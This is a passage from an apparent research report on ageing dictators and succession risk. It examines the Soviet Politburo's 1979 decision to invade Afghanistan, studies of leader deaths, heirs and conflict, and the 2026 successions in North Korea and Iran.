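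Ogarkov and two deputies also put their objections in writing. Ustinov read the report, signed it and gave it back, saying it was too late. Much of this account comes from Valentin Varennikov, one of the deputies. After the war went badly, generals had an obvious reason to emphasize their opposition, but Lyakhovskiy reports similar objections from other officers. Ogarkov did not resist every step, since he had signed the proposal to send the 500 men.

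The Politburo's decision of 12 December is a single page handwritten by Konstantin Chernenko. The text appears in the Wilson Center's *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev regarding the situation in Afghanistan* (1979), although it is a resolution, not a letter. It refers to "the situation in 'A'" and mentions neither Afghanistan nor troops. The Politburo approved unspecified "measures" proposed by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko, and told the three men to carry them out and report back. The Cold War International History Project's *Documents on the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (2001) explains that Chernenko wrote the resolution by hand so that the typists would not find out.

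The resolution lists Brezhnev and ten others as present, but the list is unreliable. Ponomarev, who is on it, later said nobody had asked his advice. Leonid Zamyatin, a senior party official, said only Brezhnev, Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko had met, with Chernenko as secretary. Lyakhovskiy considers one version in which a small group decided and the other members signed afterwards. The Ukrainian party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, dated his signature 26 December, when Soviet troops were already in Afghanistan.

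| Participant | Post | Age on 12 December 1979 | Health and death | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonid Brezhnev | Party leader | 72 | Seriously ill for years; died 1982 | Supported Andropov and signed |
| Yuri Andropov | KGB chairman | 65 | Kidney disease; died 1984 | Proposed removing Amin |
| Dmitry Ustinov | Defence minister | 71 | Died 1984 | Ordered the military preparations |
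| Andrei Gromyko | Foreign minister | 70 | Died 1989 | Supported the plan and helped direct it |
| Mikhail Suslov | Chief ideologist | 77 | Died 1982 | Met the inner group on 8 December and signed |
| Konstantin Chernenko | Party secretary | 68 | Lung disease; died 1985 | Wrote out the resolution |
| Andrei Kirilenko | Party secretary | 73 | Died 1990 | Supported Andropov against Ogarkov and signed |
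| Arvid Pelshe | Head of party discipline | 80 | Died 1983 | Signed |
| Nikolai Tikhonov | Deputy premier | 74 | Died 1997 | Signed |
| Viktor Grishin | Moscow party leader | 65 | Died 1992 | Signed |
| Boris Ponomarev | Head of the party's international department | 74 | Died 1995 | Listed as present, but said nobody consulted him |
| Alexei Kosygin | Premier | 75 | Died 1980 | Opposed the invasion, was absent and did not sign |
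| Volodymyr Shcherbytsky | Ukrainian party leader | 61 | Died 1990 | Signed on 26 December |
| Nikolai Ogarkov | Chief of the General Staff | 62 | Died 1994 | Objected, then carried out orders |

The average age of the eleven men listed as present was almost 72. But within the leadership, support for the invasion did not rise with age. Andropov, who proposed the operation, was one of the two youngest men on the list, while Kosygin, who opposed it, was older than most of them.

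Lyakhovskiy suggests that the Politburo may have approved only using forces already in Afghanistan to remove Amin. Soviet officials in Kabul then reported that these forces could not do it, and the leadership gave an oral order to invade. If he is right, some of the men who signed on 12 December did not know they were authorizing a war.

### Could Brezhnev still decide?

From the mid-1970s, Brezhnev suffered from poor circulation in the brain and relied on sedatives, which often left him drowsy and hard to understand. Chazov wrote that the rest of the leadership knew about Brezhnev's condition and kept quiet, because a powerless Brezhnev protected their positions. His absence from the first two meetings in March also supports the view that he was no longer in charge. When his colleagues wanted to tell him what they had decided, Kirilenko had to ask Chernenko to try to reach him.

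But Brezhnev had been just as dependent on his colleagues in March, when they made a careful decision without him. He also played some part in the December decision. In Gromyko's account, Brezhnev called in Suslov and told him they had to choose at once between ignoring the Afghan request for aid and saving "the people's power". According to Lyakhovskiy, Politburo members still tried to find out Brezhnev's opinion in advance and adapted their own to it. His anger about Taraki could therefore influence them even if he could no longer follow a long argument.

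Brezhnev did not question the plan, and his illness was probably part of the reason. A healthier leader might have asked why Andropov had changed his mind since March, or made Ustinov answer Ogarkov's objections. Instead, Brezhnev sided with Andropov. His illness helps explain why nobody stopped the plan, but not why Andropov proposed it.

### A small group deciding for an ailing leader

Several documents support the view that a small group took over. The resolution of 12 December puts three ministers in charge of carrying out their own proposal. The late signatures and the statements by Ponomarev and Zamyatin suggest that other Politburo members had little or no say. Lyakhovskiy traces the arrangement to Brezhnev's illness, which had left Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and Ponomarev to handle foreign policy at the highest level during the 1970s. The Cold War International History Project dossier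 concludes that no full Politburo meeting approved the invasion until after it had taken place.

Gromyko claimed that the whole Politburo had decided unanimously, and Chazov called it a myth that only a few people had known about the preparations. Both could be partly right, since someone could know about the preparations without influencing them. The witnesses also had reasons to slant their accounts, as Gromyko wanted to share responsibility for the decision and Ponomarev wanted to escape it.

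The arrangement resembles the relationship between a sick ruler and his court that Post and Robins describe, but it does not explain the choice of war, since the same small group had written the April report against sending ground troops. The group's power became dangerous in December because its members now agreed on the operation and met where Kosygin could not argue with them. Leonid Shebarshin, who later headed Soviet foreign intelligence, said that extreme secrecy had prevented any critical analysis of Afghanistan's politics, religion or history.

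### Manoeuvring over the succession

Brezhnev's colleagues knew that he would not lead for much longer, so they may have been competing to succeed him. Andropov, then head of the KGB, succeeded him three years later with Ustinov's support. If he already had that ambition in 1979, he might have wanted to look decisive or to avoid being blamed for losing Afghanistan. Lyakhovskiy writes that Andropov had promised to keep Taraki safe and that Brezhnev blamed him for failing to do so. He also thinks that Politburo members signed the decision to invade because they feared losing their posts.

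This explanation has the least support of the four. The evidence for it is circumstantial, and none of the documents from December shows anyone discussing the succession. Politicians rarely write down such motives, so their absence from the documents does not rule them out. But ambition could just as easily have made Andropov avoid a war that might ruin his chances. Chazov, who saw him often at the time, remembered him as unusually tense and at times unsure of himself.

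### Fear of losing Afghanistan

The leaders' own papers mostly concern what would happen if Amin stayed in power. The October report raised the possibility that he would turn to the West, and this was the main warning in Andropov's letter. *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (Andropov and Gromyko, 1979), written four days after the attack on the palace, justified the invasion by citing the crisis that Amin's coup and repression had caused.

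The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet leaders really feared that Amin would side with the Americans. It rejects the view, common in Washington at the time, that the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Indian Ocean. The Cold War International History Project emphasizes the leaders' fear of Islamic radicalism more. The two explanations are compatible, because the leaders thought they would lose Afghanistan whether Amin changed sides or the rebels defeated him.

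The fear that Afghanistan would align with the United States had little basis. A former KGB officer recalled in Time's *The Soviets* that the KGB suspected Amin of links to the CIA but had no proof. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director at the time, said in 1995 that Afghanistan had not been a priority for the agency. Marshall Shulman, who had advised the US secretary of state, thought Amin might have been seeking more independence from Moscow, which Soviet officials could have mistaken for treachery.

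Amin's behaviour in December also suggests that he was not planning to change sides. On 2 December, he asked for a Soviet regiment for one northern province. In meetings with the KGB on 12 and 17 December, he said that the Soviet Union could put garrisons wherever it wanted. A leader who was about to join the Americans would have had little reason to invite an army that could remove him.

The invasion produced the American involvement the Soviet leaders had feared. President Carter approved lethal aid to the Afghan rebels within days, according to the State Department.

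### What changed between March and December

The Soviet leaders were nine months older in December, and Brezhnev may have become weaker, but neither change seems large enough to explain why they reversed their March decision. Political circumstances had changed much more. In March, Taraki wanted the Soviet army to help a failing government fight its own population. By December, Amin had killed Taraki, and the Soviet leaders thought they could solve the problem simply by replacing Amin.

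They also believed they now had less to lose by invading. Brezhnev had already met Carter and signed SALT II in June, so that meeting was no longer at risk, and it was unclear whether the US Senate would ratify the treaty. On 12 December, NATO ministers approved new American missiles for Western Europe. Lyakhovskiy writes that Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko then felt they had nothing left to lose. But Ustinov had ordered preparations two days earlier, so NATO's decision can at most have removed remaining doubts. They also still had something to lose, because on 6 December Carter's national security adviser had told Dobrynin that he expected the Senate to ratify SALT II in March 1980, and the two had discussed a visit by Brezhnev to the United States.

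The way the leaders made the decision had also changed by December. In March, more than a dozen officials took part, and Kosygin's conversation with Taraki changed several minds overnight. In December, Kosygin was absent from the decisive meeting, Ustinov dismissed Ogarkov's objections, and other members may have learned of the decision only when they had to sign it. The invasion might not have happened if the Politburo had repeated the March discussion with the same participants and the same freedom to disagree.

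A short time horizon explains little of the decision to invade. The ministers seem to have wrongly expected a quick war, rather than accepted a long one because they expected to die before it ended. Zamyatin recalled Ustinov's assurance that the troops would leave within three or four months, and Ustinov thought that some rebels would drop their weapons as soon as the Soviet army appeared. The leaders also saw the invasion as a way to avoid a loss, which may have made them more willing to gamble.

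### The successions of 1982 to 1985

Suslov died in January 1982 and Brezhnev in November. Andropov took over, but his kidneys failed within months, and he was governing from hospital towards the end, before he died in February 1984. His successor, Chernenko, had severe emphysema and died in March 1985.

These deaths changed Soviet policy little. The war in Afghanistan continued under Andropov and Chernenko, partly because Gromyko remained foreign minister throughout and Ustinov defence minister until he died in December 1984. Relations with the United States did change, but the changes did not correspond to the leaders' health. Soviet negotiators left the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when the new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. In January 1985, when Chernenko was close to death, Gromyko agreed to new arms talks.

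Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985 at the age of 54. In November 1986, the Politburo agreed to aim for a withdrawal from Afghanistan within two years, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989. Gorbachev was much younger and healthier than his predecessors, but he also had advantages unrelated to age. He had not helped plan the invasion, so he could end the war without admitting a personal mistake. He also knew the losses from seven years of fighting. Gromyko, one of the three ministers who had directed the invasion, was 77 and still in the Politburo when it adopted the new aim.

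### How far one case can go

The refusal in March shows that an old and ailing leadership does not necessarily take military risks. The events of December show one way illness can make a bad decision more likely. A few ministers take over the work of a leader who cannot check their claims, and shut out people who disagree. The documents support this account well, but they cannot show how often this happens under other sick leaders or what a healthy Brezhnev would have done.

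Two of Brezhnev's other decisions offer a limited comparison. In 1968, when he was 61 and in much better health, he sent troops into Czechoslovakia. In 1980 and 1981, when he was older and more ill than when he decided to invade Afghanistan, he did not invade Poland despite a serious challenge to its communist government. Lyakhovskiy thinks the war in Afghanistan may have been the main reason for this restraint. If so, the lessons of that war and the troops already committed to it influenced the decision on Poland more than the leaders' age did.

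## Theory and statistics on leader death and succession

Three Soviet leaders died in office between 1982 and 1985, and none of the deaths led to a coup or a new war. This is close to the normal outcome when a dictator dies. Most regimes survive, and the main study of natural deaths found no unusual change in wars afterwards, although it covered too few cases to rule out an effect. There is more evidence of risk before and after the handover. Long-ruling autocrats tend to become more repressive towards the end of their rule, and disputes are more likely to escalate under an autocrat who has recently inherited a regime.

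### The crown-prince problem

As a dictator ages, his supporters begin to wonder who will reward them after his death. If he has not named an heir, they cannot agree in advance on whom to back, and each has a reason to prepare for a fight or seize power before someone else does. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. Naming an heir solves it, but gives one man both a motive to remove the ruler and a position from which to gather allies. The political scientist John Herz described this crown-prince problem in 1952.

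The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a young heir is less dangerous because he would still have many years to rule if he waited. Suppose that a ruler of 70 has ten years to live and that his possible heirs expect to live to 80. Each heir cares only about how many years he will rule, and a coup has an even chance of success but costs him his life if it fails. A son of 35 who waits will rule for 35 years. A coup now would give him an even chance of 45 years, or 22.5 years on average, so he waits. A brother of 65 would rule for only five years if he waited, but a coup would give him an even chance of 15 years, or 7.5 on average, so he does better by attempting one.

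The ruler has to weigh this danger against the loyalty that an heir brings. With some invented yearly risks, his choice might look like this:

| Choice | Risk of revolt by supporters | Risk of coup by the heir | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heir | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Brother of 65 | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Son of 35 | 4% | 2% | 6% |

Either heir makes the supporters more loyal, but the brother adds more danger than he removes. The son, too, will wait only if he is confident enough that he will still be the heir in ten years. If he thinks his chance of inheriting is below about 64 percent, waiting is worth less than 22.5 years to him, so he also does better with a coup. A ruler who keeps changing his choice of heir can therefore give even a young heir a reason to attempt one.

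Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, explain that authoritarian rulers usually resist naming a successor because he might build a base of support and use it to remove them early. Other members of the elite may also rebel against the choice, as they did when Hosni Mubarak seemed to favour his son in Egypt and Robert Mugabe his wife in Zimbabwe. Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The prince*, reach a similar result with a formal model in which appointing a successor alters the conflicts among the ruler's potential challengers but makes the successor a dangerous threat.

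A legacy motive makes choosing a successor harder. *The Successor's Dilemma in Authoritarian Regimes* models dictators who care about both power and a legacy of greatness. The successor needs a power base to continue the dictator's work, but once he has one, the dictator tends to see him as a threat and remove him. A weak successor is safer for the dictator but cannot hold the regime together. *Last step to the throne* points out that choosing and preparing a successor may take years. An 80-year-old ruler who removes a capable heir may not live long enough to prepare another.

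### How succession rules change the danger

European monarchies provide the largest test of Tullock's argument. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. The throne went to the king's eldest son under primogeniture, and to his eldest brother before any of his sons under agnatic seniority. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. The researchers counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

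| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs under primogeniture had a 75 percent lower risk of deposition at any given point in their reign than elected monarchs. The risk was 63 percent lower after they controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. But perhaps only strong kings could impose primogeniture, in which case their strength might explain the lower risk. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods before and after a country changed its rule. The risk was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture, but this comparison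 is based on much less evidence because only 12 states changed their rules.

Agnatic seniority was more dangerous to rulers than election in the same comparison. This suggests that an heir of similar age threatens a ruler more than having no clear heir does, which helps explain why modern dictators put off naming a successor. In the study, monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were also four to six times as likely to lose their thrones as those whose sons did. That figure probably exaggerates the danger from brothers, because a man who overthrows his brother becomes the successor through the coup, while a deposed king's son rarely inherits.

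Primogeniture made monarchs safer at home, but it sometimes put children or incompetents on the throne, and at first it raised the risk that foreign enemies would depose the monarch. It became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, ten still existed at the end of the period, and foreign conquest ended only one of the other nine. None of the 11 states that used only election or seniority survived. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, and the same pattern could appear if states that were already stronger found it easier to adopt a stable rule.

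They also examined 44 modern monarchs in nine absolute monarchies, where the evidence is much thinner. No monarch who came to the throne under primogeniture in Bahrain, Brunei or Morocco was deposed. Each of the other states, which mix seniority, appointment and election, had at least one deposition.

A ruling party with an established way of choosing leaders can reassure supporters without relying on a ruler's son. Its members can expect to keep their positions after the current leader dies, so they have less reason to fight over the succession. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party managed a series of peaceful handovers in this way. In a 2007 study of modern autocracies, summarized by Kokkonen and Sundell, Jason Brownlee found that hereditary succession is unlikely where the party existed before the ruler. Where the ruler came first and the party has never chosen a leader, the elite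 is more likely to accept his son, because the alternative is an open struggle. Personalist regimes that outlived their founders have often passed from father to son, as under the Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti.

### Natural deaths as experiments

It is hard to measure how much a change of leader matters, because leaders usually lose power for reasons that may also affect how the country does afterwards. For example, voters dismiss governments in recessions, and officers plan coups when a regime is weak. When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing has little to do with the economy, so it is close to random.

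In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used this idea to study economic growth. They compiled data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office, 65 of them from natural causes, 12 in accidents and 28 by assassination. They excluded the assassinations and had enough economic data to study 57 of the other deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

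Growth varies from year to year whoever is in charge, so some difference would appear even if leaders had no influence. The test is whether the differences are larger than usual. In simplified form:

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ measures the ordinary variation in annual growth, T is the number of years on each side of the death, θ is the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality, and ρ measures how similar successive leaders are. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero and only the first term remains. The actual variance was 1.312 times as large as that term. If successive leaders are unrelated (ρ = 0), θ² equals 0.312 × σ²/T. With σ at 0.060 and T at 5, θ is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. If rulers choose successors who resemble them, the true effect is larger, because growth changes less when a similar leader takes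 over.

The effect came from autocracies, where Jones and Olken estimated it at 2.1 points a year. It was strongest in autocracies without political parties or legislatures. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Two checks support the result. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and Jones and Olken found nothing unusual when they repeated the analysis as if each death had happened five or six years earlier.

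The direction of the change was unpredictable. After Mao Zedong's death, average growth in China rose from 1.7 to 5.9 percent a year, but across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero. When an unconstrained ruler dies, the next leader may therefore be much better or much worse. The study also found large changes in inflation after autocrats died, but only ambiguous evidence on fiscal and trade policy. It did not examine technology policy. If the pattern carries over, limits on AI development that another government has agreed with a personalist ruler would depend on his survival, even if his regime outlives him.

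Assassination attempts provide a similar comparison, because luck often decides whether a bullet or bomb kills its target. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Successful attempts also changed the intensity of small-scale conflicts. Part of the 13-point gap could come from crackdowns by autocrats who survived. The result also may not apply to autocrats who die naturally, since they may not have active enemies and their regimes may be more secure.

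### The ruler's last years

In a personal dictatorship, the succession influences policy before it happens. Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the certainty of a future crisis "casts a long shadow before". The ruler's last years are hard to identify at the time, because a dictator who looks as if he must soon go may have another decade or more. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that autocrats who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years since 1992 ended up ruling for a median of 30 years, and the most personalist ones for an average of 36.

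Repression is the clearest sign of riskier policy in this period. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that it rises towards the end of long tenures, most of all under rulers who eventually die in office. Islam Karimov's forces used violence against protesters in Andijan, Uzbekistan, in 2005, and Lansana Conté's forces killed at least 30 people in Guinea in 2007. Both men stayed in power until they died. But the approach of death may not be what increases repression, because some rulers who used less of it may have lost power earlier, which would leave more of the harshest rulers among those who die in office.

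Opponents, by contrast, seem to become more patient, which *Alternation through Death* explained by their ability to wait for an old dictator to die. An earlier version of the study by Magni Berton and Panel (2014), *Elderhood and compliance*, identifies the dictatorships where this happens. It covers 149 countries from 1946 to 2001 and 171 outbreaks of conflict over control of the government, each with at least 25 battle deaths. In autocracies without a single ruling party, a military junta or a royal family, the odds of an outbreak fell by about 5 percent with each year of the leader's age, after the researchers accounted for his years in office. Age made no detectable difference under military or single-party rule, where opponents can hope the organization will replace its leader. In monarchies the odds rose with age, but that estimate depends on only six conflicts.

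A second model in the paper compares these weakly institutionalized autocracies with all other regimes. Their odds of conflict are about seven times higher for a hypothetical ruler aged zero, and fall by 3 percent with each year of the ruler's age. A ruler of 40 therefore faces about twice the odds of a leader elsewhere, a ruler of 64 faces the same odds, and a ruler of 80 faces odds almost 40 percent lower. Magni Berton and Panel conclude that age does not make up for the danger of the regime, but these estimates suggest that, for old rulers at least, the effect of opponents waiting may fully offset the lack of institutions.

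The evidence on economic policy is mixed. Magni Berton and Panel cite research by Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, who found that ageing dictators produce less growth and attributed this to their shorter time horizons. If age itself reduced growth, growth should improve most after the deaths of the oldest rulers. But Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his tenure predicted how growth changed after he died. Their sample is small, though, and a bad successor could cancel out the gain from an old ruler's death.

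There is no comparable evidence that rulers take more military risks in their last years. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argue that leaders who expect to be removed violently have a reason to start conflicts abroad. But that threat usually declines for long-serving autocrats. Half of the personalist rulers in the post-Cold War data who were at least 65 and had ruled for 20 years or more died in office, and coups against such men are rare. None of these studies compares the disputes that rulers started shortly before a natural death with those that the same men started earlier, so the hypothesis that dying dictators risk a last war is supported mainly by individual cases.

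### The handover

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) is the main evidence against expecting chaos when an autocrat dies. It covers all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The table shows the results that the two researchers reported in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
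|---|---|---|
| Regime intact after one year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact after five years | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| New dictatorship, if the regime fell | 70% | 54% |
| Democracy, if the regime fell | 30% | 46% |

These percentages imply that about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and only about three of those became democracies. The researchers attribute the other regimes' survival to the interests of the officials and officers who supported the ruler until he died. They risk losing their positions if they fight over the succession, so they tend to unite behind someone who will protect their privileges, as happened in Uzbekistan after Karimov's death in 2016.

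Comparing leaders' deaths with other exits makes the aftermath of a death look calmer than it is, because many of those other exits were themselves coups or revolts. It would be better to compare deaths with years when the same kinds of regime kept their leaders. A 6 percent chance of a coup is low compared with 32 percent, but it might still be higher than in one of those years. The absolute survival rates are more informative because they don't depend on the choice of comparison. Almost nine in ten regimes lasted through the first year, when fighting over the succession should be most intense.

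Personalist regimes are more likely to collapse when their leader dies. According to Good Authority, 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships did, compared with 6 percent of those with strong parties or other institutions. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk. Most personalist regimes survived, and a researcher interviewed for Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) similarly put their survival rate at about 80 percent.

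Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) seem to give a less reassuring figure. After autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years left office, the same regime continued in only 45 percent of cases, a new dictatorship followed in 31 percent, and democracy followed in 24 percent. But these cases include rulers whom protesters or rebels overthrew, and exclude monarchies. After personalist rulers aged 65 or more left, democracy followed in 8 percent of cases. Few rulers meet all these conditions, so one or two different outcomes could change that percentage noticeably.

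Civil conflict presents a similar difficulty. Magni Berton and Panel found that the odds of an outbreak were about three times higher in years when the leader changed, and about five times higher in weakly institutionalized autocracies. But these figures combine natural deaths with coups and revolts, and a rebellion can force a leader out. They show that changes of leader and civil wars occur together in dictatorships, but not that a leader's natural death causes a war.

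The best direct evidence on foreign wars is a null result. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or external conflicts around the deaths in their 2005 study, but they warned that such events may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. As a rough illustration, if a country normally has a 2 percent chance of entering a war in a given year, the 57 successors would together enter about one war in their first year, or about two if a leader's death doubled the risk. But two or more wars would occur about a third of the time even if the deaths had no effect, so a doubling of the risk could easily go undetected.

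### The heir's first years

A new leader's rivals abroad don't know how willing he is to fight. The political scientist Scott Wolford argues that this uncertainty can lead to wars that neither side wants, a problem he and his colleagues call the turnover trap. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes a rival who makes demands to find out whether the newcomer is weak enough to give up something valuable. The newcomer knows that giving in would invite more demands, so he acts more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve.

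Suppose a new leader would lose 4 points by accepting a demand, while resisting carries a one-in-three chance of a war in which he would lose 30. If this were the only demand he would face, he would accept it, since 4 is less than the expected loss of 10 from resisting. But if giving in would lead to three more demands of the same size, he would lose 16 in total, so he resists. The rival, who expected an easy gain, may then end up in a war. An established leader faces less pressure to resist because his rivals have already seen how he responds.

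Amanda Licht, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Wolford tested when the trap occurs, using disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007. Escalation was more common when a democracy had just changed its governing party, and when a new autocrat had close ties to the previous regime. In a democracy, a successor from the same party answers to the same voters and allies, so rivals think they know what he will do. A leader from another party is less predictable and usually has a secure term ahead, so rivals have more reason to find out how he responds.

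Autocracies show the opposite pattern because of domestic politics. A leader who has just seized power is busy eliminating rivals at home, and foreign governments may not bother to test someone who could be gone in months. An heir takes over a more secure regime, so he has more freedom to look abroad. He is also less bound by his predecessor's policies than a democratic heir. Licht and her colleagues cite Bashar al-Assad, who inherited Syria from his father in 2000. People initially saw him as a mild, Western-educated doctor, but he later proved willing to wage war. Under both kinds of regime, the risk of escalation falls as leaders and their foreign rivals learn about each other.

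This result is compatible with Valenzuela Correa and Smith's finding that new autocrats are unlikely to get into disputes. An heir might enter few disputes but be more likely to let one grow into a serious confrontation. The evidence is weaker than a natural experiment because regimes with an orderly succession differ from those that fall to coups, and because an heir may inherit a quarrel that was already getting worse. A rival could similarly test whether a new leader would enforce an AI agreement, but the study covers only militarized disputes.

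According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, domestic repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he was a personalist ruler who had governed for 20 years or more. They suggest that repression may simply be returning to normal after rising in his last years. They expect more continuity in foreign policy when a ruler dies in office, because the successor usually comes from an elite that shares the old ruler's aims. Successors to personalist rulers have often been less skilled at keeping control, as recent unrest in Venezuela and Cuba suggests, though there are few cases.

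By one of Kokkonen and Sundell's two measures of deposition, a monarch's risk of losing the throne rose by about 2 percent with each additional year of age at accession, perhaps because the elite expected a younger king to reward them for longer. The other measure showed no clear effect. If the first result is right, a young heir to a stable autocracy is relatively safe from his own court, but that security may also make foreign rivals want to test him.

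## Recent and pending successions in North Korea, Iran, China and Russia

Power passed from father to son in North Korea in 2011 and in Iran in 2026. China and Russia have rulers in their seventies and no named heir. In each country, outside analysts have linked a dangerous military decision, actual or feared, to the ruler's age, his wish for a place in history or the succession. The timing sometimes supports such a link, but each case also has an explanation unrelated to age. None of these governments publishes its deliberations, so almost every statement about why these rulers acted is an outsider's inference.

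| Country | Ruler's age | Heir | Risky decisions or fears | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Kim Jong Il, about 67 at his stroke and 70 at his death | A son, chosen after the stroke | Two deadly attacks on South Korea in 2010 | An old dispute over the sea border |
| Iran | Ali Khamenei, 86 when he was killed | None publicly named | Longer-range missile launches, open debate about a nuclear bomb | The war with the United States and Israel |
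| China | Xi Jinping, 73 | None | A possible attack on Taiwan | A shared party aim and the military balance |
| Russia | Vladimir Putin, 69 at the invasion | None | The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Control over Ukraine, fear of NATO, hope of a quick win |

### North Korea

Kim Jong Il had no recognized heir when he had a stroke in August 2008. Within months he apparently chose his youngest son, Kim Jong Un, whom he made a general and appointed to his first public posts in September 2010. In March 2010, six months before those appointments, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank and 46 sailors died. Investigators from South Korea and several other countries blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. In November, two months after the appointments, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people.

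Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said in 2010 that he suspected Kim Jong Un, the heir, had to prove himself to the army. An earlier succession offers some support for this idea. North Korean agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon in 1983 and a South Korean airliner in 1987, while Kim Il Sung was preparing Kim Jong Il to take over. But North Korean commandos also tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, when Kim Il Sung was 55 and no succession was expected soon.

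The dispute over the sea border could explain the 2010 attacks even if the succession played no part. The two navies had fought there in 1999, 2002 and November 2009, and the last clash left a North Korean patrol boat badly damaged, which gave the North's navy a motive for revenge. The shelling of Yeonpyeong followed a South Korean firing exercise in waters that the North claims. The succession may have made Kim Jong Il more willing to approve retaliation, but he had reasons to retaliate anyway. There is also little sign that his stroke had left others in charge. Bill Clinton met him in August 2009 and found him able to hold a long conversation.

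Kim Jong Un was still in his twenties when his father died in December 2011. He launched a long-range rocket four months later, although his government had just promised the United States a pause in such launches. He tested a nuclear device in February 2013 and had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, a powerful official, executed that December. This resembles the pattern Licht and her colleagues found, in which a secure heir has more freedom to confront foreign rivals. However, Kim inherited the nuclear programme from his father, who had tested devices in 2006 and 2009. Kim made his largest commitment of troops abroad, to Russia's war against Ukraine, in 2024, almost 13 years after he took power.

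Kim now seems to be preparing his own succession very early. International Business Times' *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir* gives his age as 42, two years below Pew's figure, and his daughter's as about 13. It reports that South Korea's National Intelligence Service told lawmakers in February 2026 that Kim Ju Ae was at the stage of internal appointment as successor, and in September that her father had effectively designated her. The agency is trying to find out whether Kim has a son, but thinks a son would not be in a position to succeed him, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong-un has a son* (2026).

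South Korea's intelligence agency relies heavily on how state media present Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae. About 60 percent of her public appearances had a military theme, and the footage shows her as if she were taking part in nuclear and missile operations (UA.News, *South Korean intelligence considers Kim Ju Ae a likely successor*). Hong Min, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, considers this weak evidence. He pointed out in Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문) that Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un gained experience in the party and the army as they became heirs. Kim Ju Ae cannot do the same yet, because party members must be at least 18 (Michigan Public, 2026). Her father might also bring her to missile launches to show that the weapons will outlast him, whoever inherits them.

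If the agency is right, Kim has chosen the kind of heir that Tullock considered least dangerous. A girl of 13 has no faction, and she would inherit at about 41 if her father lived to 70. The choice does little to protect the regime if he dies soon. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, names his sister, Kim Yo Jong, as the more plausible successor in that case. But South Korea's intelligence chief told lawmakers in April that she has no independent power. If Kim dies in the next few years, his chosen heir could therefore have to compete with her more experienced aunt while still a child, with generals deciding between them.

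### Iran

Ali Khamenei had led Iran for almost 37 years when American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. On 8 March, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics that chooses the supreme leader, announced that it had elected his son Mojtaba, who was 56 and had been wounded in the same strikes.

The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic Republic, pushed the choice through. *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) cites five Iranian sources, who said that a group of ayatollahs disliked a hereditary succession and delayed the announcement for hours. The Guards argued that the war required a fast decision and a leader who would defy the United States. They also threatened critics, according to one source. A member of the Assembly said that 85 to 90 percent of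 those present supported the choice, but did not say how many attended. In 1989, by contrast, a politician swayed the Assembly by saying that the dying Ayatollah Khomeini had whispered Khamenei's name to him.

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since. People familiar with the government's deliberations told Reuters that he mostly legitimized his generals' decisions (*Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role*, 2026). They said real power lay with the Supreme National Security Council, his own office and the Guards, whose commander, Ahmad Vahidi, was the central figure in the ceasefire talks. A Pakistani official who followed the negotiations complained that Iran sometimes needed two or three days to reply, because nobody seemed to be in sole command.

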